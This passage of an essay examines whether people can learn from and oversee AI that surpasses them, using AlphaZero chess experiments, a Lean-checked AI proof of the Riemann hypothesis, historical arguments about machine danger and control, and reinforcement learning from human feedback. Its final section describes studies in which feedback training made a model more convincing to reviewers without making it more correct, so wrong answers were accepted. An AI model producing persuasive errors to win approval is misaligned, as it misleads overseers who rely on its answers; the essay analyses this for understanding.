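| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first put it on another square, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour lured the pawn forward and weakened the black king's defences, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. People can follow this idea once they see it, though the grandmaster had missed it.

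The experiment has serious limits. It had only four participants and no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues also mention that the grandmasters may have just learned to expect strange moves. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The reported standard error of 0.12 puzzles per idea also looks too small. Scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The usual calculation then gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which weakens the evidence for a gain but doesn't make it negligible.

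The grandmasters saw only ideas that had already proved easy to teach to another program, so we can learn very little about the rest from their scores. The experiment is decent evidence that humans can learn some of what a superhuman machine knows, but no evidence that they can learn all of it.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a chess network other than AlphaZero that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The deeper layers therefore seem to use ideas that people don't have. People may still be able to learn them, since Schut and colleagues found teachable ideas in AlphaZero's late layers.

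### Proofs that people trust before they understand them

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case than a chess move. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as almost unreadable. Alpöge said that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, admitting that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. At ten pages a day, it would take 16 years to read. The Lean and Mathlib organisations nevertheless declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release.

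On the day of the release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without such a machine. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Mathematicians therefore had much better grounds for believing the machine's proof than Masullo's, even though only Masullo's was readable.

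This is less of a break with the past than it sounds. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which arises because no researcher can verify every result. Mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they had not read, trusting that some colleague had. With Lean they can trust a checker instead. Important theorems have also been proved before without anyone following the full proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. But people devised that argument and understood its plan, leaving only the cases to the computer, whereas they have yet to follow most of the argument in the Riemann proof.

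De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be something people can share and learn from. They may well be right about what mathematicians want from a proof. But if we adopt their definition, we need another word for an argument that establishes beyond reasonable doubt that a statement is true, and Alpöge's code would still be such an argument.

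There is also little sign that the proof is permanently beyond people. Alpöge could describe its central idea in a short note, and he expects most of the code to turn out to be unnecessary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the ideas can be distilled, though he expects it to take years.

In one encouraging case, a formal proof helped people towards a clearer one. In 2020 the German mathematician Peter Scholze challenged Lean's users to check a theorem of his because he had small doubts about the proof. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof and simplified it along the way, without fully understanding it. But Scholze had understood his own argument at the start, and there may be no such person to ask about most of the Riemann proof.

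### Two inferences about advanced AI

Samuel was arguing about whether machines are dangerous when he remarked that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. Earlier in 1960, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in *Science* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them dangerous. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel replied. He argued that machines have no will and are limited by what people put into them, so Wiener's fears were misplaced.

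Deutsch comes close to making the same inference about present-day AI. When Patel asked about a program that made a fortune on the stock market, Deutsch said the valuable thing would be its owner's idea of how to search for trades. He told Walker that the fear of AI doom is "just sort of a fad or fashion".

The earlier sections give reasons to reject the claim that a machine can know only what its makers know. But even if the claim were true, it would not follow that machines were safe, because they might do harm with what their makers know. People already know how to break into computers and make weapons, and a machine with the same knowledge could work faster than they do, in thousands of copies. "Makers" is also ambiguous. A language model draws on the writing of millions of people, so it could know far more than anyone who built it without exceeding what humanity knows.

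A related inference concerns AGIs. *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* presents Deutsch as believing that they will pose no greater risk than humans. If the reason is that people and AGIs can understand the same things, the argument needs the premise that equal understanding brings equal power. An army and an unarmed tourist are all universal explainers. (Deutsch doesn't think AGIs would be harmless, since he told Walker that the most plausible disaster would be a revolt by AGIs that people had enslaved.)

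In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that once machines started to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage. More recently, others have argued that people won't be able to follow or oversee machines that surpass them.

This argument lacks a premise connecting discovery with oversight, namely that people can oversee only work they could have done or followed themselves. That premise is false for both factors and the Riemann proof. People could check the proof without following 17 million lines of code, but they had to know what the hypothesis is, confirm that the Lean statement matches it, and have good reason to trust the checkers.

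Wiener made a better argument that even if people could eventually understand any machine they built, their criticism might be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". This could happen even with ideas that people are able to understand, if the machine acts before anyone has finished checking them. People can reduce this risk by making the machine wait, but waiting helps little when nobody has a reliable test, as with a plan whose worst effects would take ten years to appear.

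### When human approval is the selector

For many tasks, the only available test is whether people approve. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which they prefer. Training then rewards the first model for answers the second predicts people will like, so it selects for what people accept.

Training a model on reviewers' approval can work well at first. Suppose that one in 100 of a model's answers to a hard question is right, and reviewers approve right answers 90% of the time. Another one in 100 is a persuasive mistake, which they approve 95% of the time. They approve only 10% of the rest. If each round of training copies answers in proportion to their approval, the obviously bad ones soon disappear. But a small advantage in approval compounds, so after 50 rounds there are about 15 persuasive mistakes for every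 right answer, even though the reviewers were good judges of nearly everything the model first produced.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people only a few minutes per question to judge a model's answers. Training the model on human feedback made it better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, and they accepted wrong answers more often.

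Selecting answers by human approval can also eliminate good ones that look wrong. Before their lessons, the four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in only 13 of 52 puzzles. The researchers had picked difficult positions, so this doesn't measure the grandmasters' general strength. In those positions, though, a program trained on the grandmasters' approval would probably have learned to play their moves. AlphaZero could learn the strange-looking moves because its training selected moves by the result of the game.

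A machine trained on human approval can still surpass its reviewers, because people often recognise a better answer than they could have produced. Training becomes unreliable where reviewers can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. This limit depends on the reviewers' judgment, not on what the designers knew. It does not make the machine safe, because further training can make its answers more convincing without making them more true.
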